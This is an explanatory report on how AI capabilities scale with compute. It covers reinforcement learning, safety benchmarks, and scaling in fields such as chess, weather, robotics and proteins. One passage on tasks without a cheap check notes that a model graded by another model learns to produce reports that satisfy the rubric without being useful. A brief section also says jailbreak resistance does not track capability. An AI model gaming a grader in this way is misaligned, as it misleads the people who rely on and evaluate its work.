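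A likely reason is that a model can compress code better than facts. One rule of a programming language applies to millions of programs, whereas one person's date of birth doesn't help predict anyone else's. A model with too few parameters has to leave facts out. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Gu and colleagues that mixed invented biographies into web text. When the biographies made up too small a share of the text, the model learned almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Recall improved abruptly above a certain share or model size, and the change also appeared in the loss.

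A developer's choice of model size therefore affects which skills it gets for its compute. These results suggest that the small models that companies train on very large amounts of text lose more recall than coding ability. The choice of test text changed the best model size by more than 30% at the smallest compute budget but by only a little over 10% at the three largest, so this effect may shrink with scale.

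### Do safety measures improve with scale?

Some safety benchmarks improve predictably with scale because they largely test knowledge or skill. In a 2024 paper, Ren and colleagues called presenting general progress in capability as progress in safety "safetywashing". They combined each model's scores on ordinary benchmarks into one measure of capability, for several dozen models, then checked how closely scores on various safety benchmarks correlated with it. Scores on tests of moral knowledge and truthfulness correlated closely with capability, but resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, did not. Knowledge useful for making weapons also rose with capability, so on that measure more capable models were less safe.

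Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities fits this pattern. The ability to recognise toxic comments appeared at 1.3e22 FLOP, and having a model judge whether its own answer is true became the better way to measure its confidence only at about 3e23 FLOP. A safe model could use both skills. But a model that can recognise abuse can still write it, and whether it does depends heavily on how its developer trains it after pre-training.

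It is less clear whether truthfulness improves predictably with scale. TruthfulQA scores jumped in the largest Gopher model and correlated closely with capability in Ren and colleagues' data. But Sun and Wang found that truthfulness was fairly independent of general reasoning and sometimes moved in the opposite direction. Their leaderboard included many models that different groups had fine-tuned for different purposes, which may have weakened the link.

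### Similar overall scores, different strengths

The best models now differ more between domains than their overall scores suggest. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and calculates separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives these figures for September 2026:

| Model | Overall ECI | Mathematics | Software engineering |
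|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 166 | 170, a record | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 164 | not given | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra led by two points overall but trailed by three in software, so even a perfectly accurate forecast of the overall index could have led someone to choose the wrong model for a programming job.

The ranking in software also depends on who chose the tests. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, called the model the state of the art in software engineering. Artificial Analysis (2026) found it level with Claude Fable 5.1 on its index of coding agents, at about 60% of the cost, while Epoch AI ranked it behind. In mathematics, OpenAI reported a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems, which leaves little room to measure further improvement on that test.

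Differences in compute alone are unlikely to produce such uneven profiles, since extra pre-training compute tends to help with most tasks. Developers also choose which data to buy and which tasks to train models on with reinforcement learning, which is easier when a computer can check the answers.

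## Where does reinforcement learning turn compute into skill?

Reinforcement learning improves a model most reliably on tasks whose results a computer can check and that the model already completes some of the time. The model has to write its own examples, and if none of them succeeds, it usually learns nothing from the compute. In pre-training, by contrast, every token of text gives the model something to learn from.

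### Attempt, check, update

Most of the studies below use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) or a close variant. One training step works like this:

1. The developer selects a batch of problems with known answers or automatic tests.
2. The model writes several attempts at each problem, which differ because it picks each token partly at random.
3. A program scores each attempt, usually 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
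4. The training procedure subtracts the problem's average score from the score of each attempt. It then makes attempts with a positive result more likely and attempts with a negative result less likely.

Suppose 2 of 16 attempts succeed. The average score is 0.125, so each success gets +0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. If all 16 fail, every result is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The same happens if all 16 succeed. The chance of getting a useful mixture depends on how often the model succeeds:

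| Model's success rate | Chance that 16 attempts include both successes and failures |
|---|---|
| 99 in 100 | 15% |
| 1 in 2 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 81% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0016% |

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) typically used 48 problems per step with 16 attempts at each, for a total of 768. At that size, a model that succeeds once in ten attempts would produce about 77 successes per step. A model that succeeds once in a million would need about 1,300 steps, on average, to produce its first success, so the developer would pay for a million attempts to get one example the model can learn from. It is usually cheaper to raise the success rate first with worked solutions, easier problems or partial credit.

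### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues did the largest published study of how this kind of training scales, using over 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) at Meta. They trained models on about 52,000 mathematics problems and tested them on 1,000 others from the same collection. Scores followed an S-shaped curve:

**R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B)**

R is the share of attempts that succeed after training with compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling, the share that R approaches as compute grows without limit. M is the compute at which R is halfway between R₀ and A, and B sets how steep the curve is.

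In one set of tests, B was about 2 for the final recipe, called ScaleRL. With B = 2, the model has made 10% of its possible gain when compute reaches a third of M, 90% at three times M and 99% at ten times M. Most of the improvement therefore happens as compute grows ninefold, from a third of M to three times M. After that, the developer has to raise the ceiling by changing the model, the problems or the method.

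The curve made good predictions. For a model with 8 billion parameters, Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and then continued to 100,000. The later scores closely followed the forecast. They also tested which choices raised the ceiling and which only helped the model approach it faster:

| Change | Main effect |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
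| A different rule for turning scores into updates | Higher ceiling |
| Larger batches | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| Longer attempts (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| A larger starting model | Higher ceiling, reached with less compute |
| Writing new attempts while the model is still updating | Faster, with nearly the same ceiling |
| Different ways of averaging and rescaling scores | Mostly speed |

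These effects overlap. When Khatri and colleagues started from the final recipe and reversed one choice at a time, most versions reached a similar ceiling and differed mainly in speed. For example, more precise arithmetic made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the other improvements were in place. They measured compute in GPU-hours, so some of the speed gain came from keeping chips busy rather than doing less arithmetic.

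The S-curve is harder to use early in a run, before the ceiling is visible. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a simpler rule in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the first 200 steps of two runs almost equally well. When the runs continued to 350 steps, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the simpler rule, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts for mathematics were reliable up to twice the original compute, but those for coding and planning were less reliable.

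### More problems or more attempts?

Generating attempts usually takes most of the compute. A developer can use that compute for more attempts per problem, more problems per training step or more training steps. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues looked for the best split using a 7-billion-parameter model and checked the pattern on two other models. The best number of attempts per problem rose with the total compute budget, then levelled off. The number of problems per step mattered little within a moderate range. When hardware limits the total number of attempts per step, they recommend using a small budget on many problems with few attempts each, and a large budget on fewer problems with more attempts each.

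Extra attempts help for different reasons on easy and hard problems. On problems the model solved 30% to 60% of the time, extra attempts made it more consistent. On problems it solved at most one time in 16, they helped it find rare successes. If the success rate is 1 in 100, going from 16 attempts to 64 raises the chance of at least one success from 15% to 47%.

Khatri and colleagues varied the number of attempts per problem between 8 and 32, keeping the total number of attempts per step fixed, and found almost no effect. They thought clearer differences might appear with much larger batches, so the choice between more problems and more attempts at each one probably matters more to developers with large budgets.

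### The starting model matters

A stronger starting model gets more from the same reinforcement learning. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics. The share of problems each model got wrong fell roughly as a power law in compute, and it fell faster for larger models:

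**k = K/(1 + N₀/N)**

Here k is the exponent of the power law, N is the number of parameters, K is the highest value k can reach and N₀ is the size at which k is half of K. Adding parameters helps less as N grows, and the benefit was already levelling off beyond 32 billion parameters. At first, the 32-billion-parameter model did better than the 72-billion-parameter one for the same compute, because it could complete more training steps. Llama 3 models followed the same formula.

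Unlike Khatri and colleagues' curve, this power law has no ceiling below a perfect score. The two may describe different stages of training, since a run that stops while the model is still improving quickly gives little evidence of where the model's score will level off.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied model size and pre-training separately, because the two usually increase together. They pre-trained small language models on the moves of human chess games, showed them examples of working through possible moves, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Models with lower pre-training loss solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning. Models pre-trained on more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. A 1-billion-parameter language model showed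 the same pattern in mathematics as its pre-training grew from 10 billion to 200 billion tokens.

Shen and colleagues also looked for the best way to divide a given compute budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning. For their 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. Starting reinforcement learning early, from a weakly pre-trained model, gave poor results. The two kinds of compute therefore work better together than as substitutes for each other, although this evidence comes from models far smaller than commercial ones.

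### Does reinforcement learning scale badly?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) that reinforcement learning gives very poor returns per unit of compute. He compared two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show how scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, rise as compute increases about 100-fold. The increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as many points. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

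OpenAI's graph for o3, the next model, fits this estimate. As reinforcement learning compute increased 10,000-fold, the AIME score rose from about 26% to 88%.

Ord then compares reinforcement learning with pre-training, where each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Earlier research suggests that getting the same improvement from inference would take about 1,000 times as much inference compute. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, it would take about 1,000,000 times as much training compute.

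Early gains still required little extra total compute because developers started with so little reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. Based on a chart from xAI, Grok 4 appears to have reached that point in July 2025. Ord expected perhaps another jump or two in reasoning ability before further scaling required large increases in total compute.

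In its reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI accepts that extra inference compute is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already solve. But it warns against relying on slopes estimated from a few points on incompletely labelled graphs. Better methods can also change the slope. Epoch AI notes that ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as ordinary GRPO's, though in much smaller runs than OpenAI's. It expects that methods have improved considerably since o1 and o3, largely through better and more varied tasks.

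Ord's largest figure is very sensitive to the slope. Doubling the slope halves the number of orders of magnitude needed, so the 10,000-fold increase becomes 100-fold and the million-fold one becomes 1,000-fold. His numbers are reasonable estimates for OpenAI's early reasoning models on competition mathematics, but they are weak evidence about later methods or other tasks.

Ord links the poor returns to how little information reinforcement learning gets from each operation, which he puts at less than a ten-thousandth of what next-token prediction gets. A constant ratio, however, would shift the curve sideways on a logarithmic graph without making it flatter. Longer attempts could flatten it. If attempts lengthen in proportion to the number of steps completed, 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps.

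Epoch AI points out that reinforcement learning also lets models do tasks that their predecessors couldn't do with any amount of inference compute. Ord's exchange rate can't be applied to those tasks, because no amount of inference is equivalent to the training. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that models often need long outputs to do such tasks, so developers pay for the training and then pay again whenever someone uses the model. But it also objects that the cost of use may not stay high, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year.

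### New abilities or better odds?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, question whether reinforcement learning adds abilities at all. They compared models before and after training, giving each up to 1,024 attempts at a problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

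Lucky guesses don't explain much of this. Yue and colleagues read the original model's correct solutions to 25 school mathematics problems it rarely solved, and found at least one with valid reasoning for 24 of them. They concluded that reinforcement learning made good solutions more frequent but left the model able to solve fewer kinds of problem. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, added new ways of reasoning.

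Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) produced a strong counterexample in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They invented a programming language for puzzles based on an old computer game about sorting robots, so no model could have seen it before. A 4-billion-parameter model failed every puzzle in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary pass-or-fail training failed because no attempt earned a reward. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and the model learned to solve a few puzzles completely. When they switched back to pass-or-fail scoring, its success rate stayed under 1% for about 450 steps and then suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

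The trained models also did fairly well on harder versions of familiar problems and on new combinations of skills, but they did badly when a problem needed a different strategy.

Reinforcement learning may not improve a model even when it has the skills a task requires. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) experimented with three small models and found that some could carry out every step of a task separately but learned nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution. A modest number of examples showing how to combine the steps made large gains possible. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) likewise found real gains only when pre-training had left room for improvement and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do.

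Reinforcement learning can raise or lower the number of problems that a single model solves when given many attempts. After Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics, it did better on problems from one competition with a single attempt but solved fewer of them with 1,024. On a planning task called BoxNet, which the original model rarely solved, its success rate with one attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

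Even that kind of improvement doesn't prove that the model learned a new method. Suppose the original model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts and training raises this to once in 100. The chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts then rises from about 1% to nearly 100%, even though the original model could already solve the problem. Cheng, Huang and colleagues prove that just changing how often a model uses its existing strategies can widen or narrow the range of problems it solves.

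The evidence from the solutions themselves is mixed. The trained model used an average of 2.7 approaches per problem, down from 3.2, but 12.7% of its answers used an approach that didn't appear in the original model's 16 attempts. In chess, Shen and colleagues found that training on easy puzzles mostly reinforced moves the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it made the model more likely to choose correct moves that it had almost never chosen before, but it also reinforced wrong ones.

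The distinction matters less to users than to researchers, because a program that works once in 100,000 attempts is useless to most people. Forecasters learn more from measuring how often the starting model succeeds. If it never succeeds, more compute may not help until the developer changes the reward or the training examples.

### Tasks without a cheap check

Mathematics problems with known answers and programming tasks with tests suit reinforcement learning because checking an attempt takes almost no work. Tests can also give partial credit, as in Sun and colleagues' experiment, whereas grading the steps of a mathematical argument takes more work.

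Human judgement is far slower. If a person needed ten minutes to judge a business report, grading 768 attempts would take 128 hours for one training step, and large runs have thousands of steps. A developer can instead have another model grade the reports against an expert's rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. But the model being trained then learns to produce whatever the grader rewards, including reports that satisfy the rubric without being useful.

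Skill gained on checkable tasks doesn't reliably carry over to other tasks. Tan and colleagues found steady gains on new mathematics problems, from school exercises to competitions, but only marginal gains in code and science. Their larger models became worse at logic puzzles. When Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained two models on the same mathematics problems, performance on many other tasks rose in one and fell in the other.

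The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that developers therefore have to buy separate data for each skill. He points to data suppliers' job advertisements for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings and consultants to write market research. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write example answers and rubrics and explain their reasoning.

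Very inefficient training may still be profitable for common office tasks, because a developer pays to teach a skill once and can then use it in billions of sessions. Patel expects more difficulty with jobs that regularly involve unfamiliar problems, including software engineering. The advertisements show that developers find specialised data worth buying, but they don't show how much a model would improve without it.

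If Patel is right, extra compute helps only as long as developers can supply suitable tasks. They can stretch the supply by reusing problems. Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed and found no significant harm from using each problem up to 25 times, but the model began to overfit at 100 uses.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. GPT-6 Astra, for example, had a near-perfect score on the hardest FrontierMath problems but scored only about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is judged at least as good as a professional's.

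Open-ended work has nevertheless improved quickly. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. A gap may remain or even widen, but a lack of automatic checks hasn't stopped progress on paid work.

That rise can't be attributed to compute alone. Between the two results, developers changed their models, training data and methods, and Anthropic ran Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, so inference compute may have contributed too. The index also counts only projects that reach a professional standard, so a modest improvement in quality could bring many nearly acceptable projects up to that standard. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning compute, a developer would need to test versions of one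 model saved at different points in a single training run, as Khatri and colleagues did with mathematics.

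## Which problems outside language models yield to more compute?

In chess, weather simulation and many other fields, planners can estimate how much extra compute will help from how fast the work grows as the problem gets larger. Each further step usually multiplies the work, so steady progress in these fields has required exponential growth in compute. Learned models have since overtaken direct calculation in several of these fields, and how much they gain from extra compute depends heavily on the supply of varied data.

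### What the mathematics allows

Suppose a program has to find the best combination of n yes-or-no choices and checks every combination. There are 2^n of them, so 1,000 times the compute raises the largest n it can handle by only about ten. Other kinds of work grow more slowly:

| How the work grows | Example | Largest n with 1,000 times the compute, starting from 50 |
|---|---|---|
| n | Reading a list of n names | 50,000 |
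| n³ | One step of a simulation on a grid n cells long, wide and high | 500 |
| 2^n | Checking every combination of n choices | 60 |

A better method can sometimes avoid most of the computation. In satisfiability problems, a program looks for true-or-false values that meet a list of logical conditions. Every known method takes exponentially long on the hardest cases, but many practical cases are easier. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) lists a problem that took over 3,000 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001. Faster chips alone can't explain a 300,000-fold speed-up in seven years. Another problem on its list still took more than 3,000 seconds in 2001, though.

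Chess programs look ahead through possible moves and replies, and the number of positions multiplies with each half-move (one move by one player). A typical position has about 35 legal moves. Good pruning, which skips moves that can't affect the choice, reduces the number to search to roughly the square root of that, or about six per turn. Six times the compute therefore lets a program look about one half-move further ahead, and 1,000 times the compute lets it look just under four further.

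Chess programs play better when they search further ahead. Grace describes an experiment from the 1970s in which Ken Thompson played versions of his program BELLE against each other, varying only how far they searched. Each extra half-move added about 200 Elo points up to a rating of 2,000, and less after that. Elo ratings measure playing strength, and a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 76%. Ten times the compute lets a program search about 1.3 half-moves further, so at the 200-point rate it should have added roughly 260 points.

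### Five fields over several decades

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), Thompson, Ge and Manso looked for the same pattern in five fields. They collected records of performance and computing power, some going back to the 1950s, and fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of compute.

| Field | Measure | Gain from ten times the compute | Variation explained by compute |
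|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% |
| Weather | Error in US temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | 0.30 to 0.36°F less | 73% to 94% |
| Protein folding | Match between predicted and real structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% |
| Oil exploration | Success rate of BP's exploratory offshore wells | 43 percentage points | 85% |

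In each field, equal gains required equal multiplications of compute. The average error in three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. At a rate of a third of a degree for each tenfold increase in compute, cutting the error by one more degree would take 1,000 times the compute. Part of the reason is that doubling the resolution of a weather model's grid in all three dimensions takes eight times the compute. Forecasters also often run the model 50 to 100 times from slightly different starting conditions.

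Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws, which explained about as much of the variation as the straight line did. The exponents were between 0.02 and 0.11, a range that includes Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for language models, 0.05.

### Did compute cause the gains?

Thompson and colleagues calculated the figures of 49% to 94% by measuring how much of the variation in performance the line accounts for. They attributed the rest to everything else, including better algorithms. This overstates compute's contribution if algorithms improved at the same time. Suppose each year's chess program has twice the compute of the last, plus a better algorithm that adds as much strength as the extra compute does. The line would fit perfectly, and the method would attribute all of the improvement to compute, even though half came from better algorithms. Thompson and colleagues accept that their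 figures include the algorithm changes needed to use more compute.

The case that more compute caused the improvement rests on what engineers in these fields already knew. The US weather agency, for example, tests whether a faster computer would help by giving a forecast more computing time than it normally gets. Organisations also kept paying for larger machines. This is good evidence that compute helps, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from it.

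In the paper's appendices, Thompson and colleagues compared changes in compute with changes in performance, instead of comparing their overall levels. The share of variation that compute explained fell from 88% to 3% in chess, from 49% to 24% in Go and from 85% to 18% in oil. In weather, the link was statistically significant only for three-day forecasts. These results are reasons for caution, but the test is harsh because programmers may need years to exploit a new machine.

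In the most direct check, Rosetta@home, a volunteer computing project, predicted protein structures with the same software and increasing amounts of compute. Ten times the compute added only 0.3 to 0.8 points on the 100-point scale, according to the table of results (3% to 8% according to the text). The gain in the main analysis was 6.7 points for the same increase, so most of it probably came from better methods that also used more compute.

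The protein and oil results are also the least secure because they rest on little data. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 protein-folding papers but could extract compute figures for only five systems. They had planned to study four oil companies but dropped three, two for having too few data points and one for implausible records. For BP, the remaining company, they first removed a decline of 14 percentage points a year, which they attribute to the easiest sites being used up. Their estimated gain of 43 points per tenfold increase in compute would add up to about 228 points over BP's 200,000-fold growth, so the estimate makes sense only if the assumed decline is right.

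Grace gives algorithms a larger share. Across the fields she examined, they contributed a third to a half of the combined gains from algorithms and hardware. Chess programs improved by about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and her noisy estimates are consistent with hardware providing half of that. She estimates that doubling processor speed adds between 0 and 60 points, so a tenfold increase adds at most about 200. On equal hardware, a leading chess program from 2006 was about 200 points weaker than a later version of itself.

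Hardware also accounts for around half of the progress in Grace's data on Go and physics simulation, but the split varies widely between problems. In simulations of magnetic materials, faster computers gave a 1,000-fold speed-up between 1970 and 1995, while better algorithms gave another ten-million-fold. Grace warns that people often choose such examples to show rapid progress. She couldn't separate the effects of hardware and algorithms on factoring large numbers, where the record grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades while the computing time used rose roughly 10,000-fold.

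### When learning replaces calculation

A learned method can change how much performance a field gets from a given amount of compute. Rosetta generated many candidate protein structures and picked a good one. At its measured rate of improvement, gaining ten points would have taken over a trillion times the compute. AlphaFold 2, a neural network trained on structures that biologists had already determined, scored about 92 out of 100 at the field's main contest in 2020. It had fewer than a billion parameters, so the gain came from learning what real structures look like rather than from a much longer search.

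Go changed in a similar way. According to Grace, before neural networks, doubling the number of simulated games a program played before each move added around 100 Elo points, and each further doubling added less. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had learned to judge positions and suggest promising moves. This guided its search better, and developers could improve play by using compute for training as well as for search. Such changes of method may be why compute alone explained only 49% of the variation in Go performance.

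**Weather.** A physics-based weather model needs a supercomputer for every forecast. A learned model uses most of its compute in training and can then make a forecast on a single chip, orders of magnitude faster. It still depends on physics-based modeling, because its main training set, ERA5, reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a physics-based model.

In *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (2026), Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues trained a plain Transformer on ERA5 weather data at budgets from 6e16 to 6e19 FLOP. Error fell predictably as compute increased over the whole range. The best model at 6e19 FLOP, with 204 million parameters, beat the leading physics-based forecast and roughly matched GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind. They estimate that GraphCast used about 1e21 FLOP, around 17 times as much.

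They then extended the curve to two larger runs, and both fell short:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Passes over the data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3e20 | 385 million | about 6 | Error higher than predicted |
| 2.25e21 | 1.24 billion | about 14 | Error higher than predicted |

Repetition of the training data is the most likely reason the error stayed above the predicted level. The models had only about 330,000 hourly snapshots from ERA5 to train on, and the larger ones began to memorise them. Techniques that discourage memorising narrowed the gap between training and test error but didn't bring the error down to the predicted level. Language models run into the same problem after about four passes over their text, but weather researchers can't collect more hours from past decades, though finer-grained records may help.

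The benefit of compute also depends on the model's design and what it predicts. *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared five learned models on the same data. In the best case, processing ten times as much training data cut the error by a factor of 3.2. Pangu's error depended on the amount of data processed and had no clear relationship with compute. Aurora was best at predicting wind and GraphCast at predicting temperature, so an average over all variables hides these differences. GraphCast used only 1% of its chips' peak speed, compared with 37% for Aurora, so the two models would get very different amounts of training from the same chips.

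Chaos limits how far ahead either approach can forecast the weather. Small errors in the measurements of today's weather grow exponentially. If they doubled every two days, forecasting ten days further ahead with the same accuracy would take starting measurements 32 times as precise. More compute can help forecasters make better use of their measurements, but it can't replace missing ones.

### Robots

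Robot models also improve predictably, at least on the measures that are easiest to record. *RoboJEPA* (2026) describes world models, which predict what will happen when a robot acts. Its developers fitted several formulas to models with 22 million to 2 billion parameters, then tested the forecasts on models with 4 billion and 8 billion. The best was:

**L = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)**

L is the prediction error, C is training compute, and E, A, α and γ are fitted constants. An ordinary power law has a fixed exponent, but here the exponent changes as compute grows. The ordinary power law's forecast errors were about three times as large, so a planner who extended a straight line on a logarithmic graph would have forecast poorly even over this short range.

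Lower prediction error doesn't guarantee that a robot will complete a task. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists one encouraging self-driving study, which used 500,000 hours of driving. Error fell as a power law in compute, and performance also improved in tests where the car's own actions affected what happened next. For robot hands, one study found that broad pre-training cut the data needed for a new task by a factor of three to five, but results were mixed without training on the new task.

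In robotics, data is usually a tighter constraint than compute. A robot that picks up the same cup 1,000 times produces 1,000 very similar recordings, so much of a robot dataset behaves like repeated data. *Mind to Hand* (2025) found that a formula designed for language models trained on repeated text also predicted its robot model's error closely. *Teach and Grow* (2026) reports that new objects and surroundings often help more than further examples of the same situation. But *The Curse of Precision* (2026) notes that a robot can cope well with unfamiliar objects and still lack the precision to handle them, because precision depends on its manipulation data.

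Training compute understates the resources that progress in robotics requires, because it leaves out the robots, their operators and the time spent resetting each scene. One dataset listed in *Physical AI*, from the company Generalist AI, has over 270,000 hours of real manipulation, or about 31 years of continuous recording.

### Proteins

Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as text models learn from words. They have plenty of data, and *A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025) argues that further scaling should help because their loss closely follows a power law. But larger models have done worse at predicting how a mutation will affect a protein, which is one of their main uses.

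*Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested six versions of the model ESM2, with 8 million to 15 billion parameters, against 154 laboratory experiments. The version with 650 million parameters beat those with 3 billion and 15 billion. *Efficient inference, training, and fine-tuning of protein language models* found that performance on 94 human proteins also peaked at 650 million parameters.

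This happens because researchers predict harm by comparing the probability the model gives to the mutated sequence with the probability it gives to the natural one, and treat a large drop as a sign of harm. A very small model gives all the options about the same probability, so every mutation looks harmless, while a very large one gives nearly all the probability to the natural amino acid at every position, so almost every mutation looks harmful. In the protein PTEN, about 20% of mutations are harmful. The 150-million-parameter model ranked them best, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.55 with measured cell growth, compared with less than 0.3 for the smallest and largest models.

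Training on more protein sequences doesn't reliably help either. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson, 2025) compared copies of one model trained on a public database as it stood in each year from 2011 to 2024. Accuracy rose and fell from year to year, dropping between 2018 and 2021 even though the database gained a billion sequences. The best correlation between the model's predictions and experimental results was 0.38. Adding laboratory results for 10% of the mutations raised it to 0.52. This test was fairly easy, though, because the model could see results for other mutations at the same positions. Spinner and colleagues don't think the models have run out of useful sequences, because accuracy still depends on which ones developers add.

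Hou and colleagues note that larger protein models are still better at predicting hidden amino acids and protein structure. According to *protein lms*, a 2026 review by the researcher arogozhnikov, ProGen3's accuracy often peaked at about 3 billion parameters, but usually kept rising with size once its developers had tuned it on experimental results. The decline in larger models may therefore come from the training goal rather than size itself.

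### When are returns reliable?

These cases suggest three conditions for reliable returns from more compute, though this is an untested interpretation based on a few fields. The first is plentiful, varied data or an accurate simulator. Chess and Go programs can generate unlimited games from the rules. Learned weather models stopped following their scaling curve when they had to reuse the same records.

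The second is a clear score that measures what people want. Whether a program wins a game is such a score, and reinforcement learning for language models works best where a similar check exists. A robot model's prediction error only partly measures how well the robot completes a task.

The third is that randomness or missing information doesn't set a hard limit close to current performance. Weather forecasts have a hard limit, but those for the next few days were far enough from it to improve for decades.

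Protein language models seem to meet the conditions, but their accuracy at predicting the effects of mutations peaks at 650 million parameters. They have hundreds of millions of sequences and a precise training score, and no known physical limit explains the peak. Up to that size, models that got better at predicting amino acids also got better at predicting the effects of mutations. One could argue that they fail the second condition because the two tasks differ, but a forecaster who checked the conditions using only the smaller models would have expected the larger ones to do better.

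## Can a weaker model catch up by thinking longer or trying more often?

A weaker model can match a stronger one on problems it already solves some of the time, as long as there is a reliable way to pick out its correct answers. In most measurements, it takes roughly 10 to 100 times more inference compute to make up for ten times less training compute. Extra inference compute can make up for a much larger training gap when answers are easy to check, but not on problems the weaker model almost never solves. The stronger model can use extra inference compute too, so the weaker one usually stays behind when both use the same amount.

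### Two ways to use more compute

Inference scaling means using more compute on each problem without changing the model. With longer reasoning, the model writes out more steps, finds mistakes and revises its answer. With repeated attempts, the model starts from scratch many times, and a person or program chooses among the results. Both methods have the model work on the whole problem, whereas a team of agents divides it up.

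Generating a token takes about a third as much arithmetic as training on one, so Chinchilla would have to generate about 4.2 trillion tokens before its inference compute equalled its training compute. Making a single answer 1,000 times longer therefore takes little compute compared with training a larger model, but doing so for every question from millions of users takes a lot.

### How many attempts does it take?

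If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

**1 − (1 − p)^k**

Here 1 − p is the chance that one attempt fails, and (1 − p)^k is the chance that all of them do.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
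| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 9.5% |

If each attempt has a small chance p of success, a model needs about 1/p attempts for a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A better model that raises p from 0.001% to 1% therefore helps about as much as making 1,000 times as many attempts with the weaker one.

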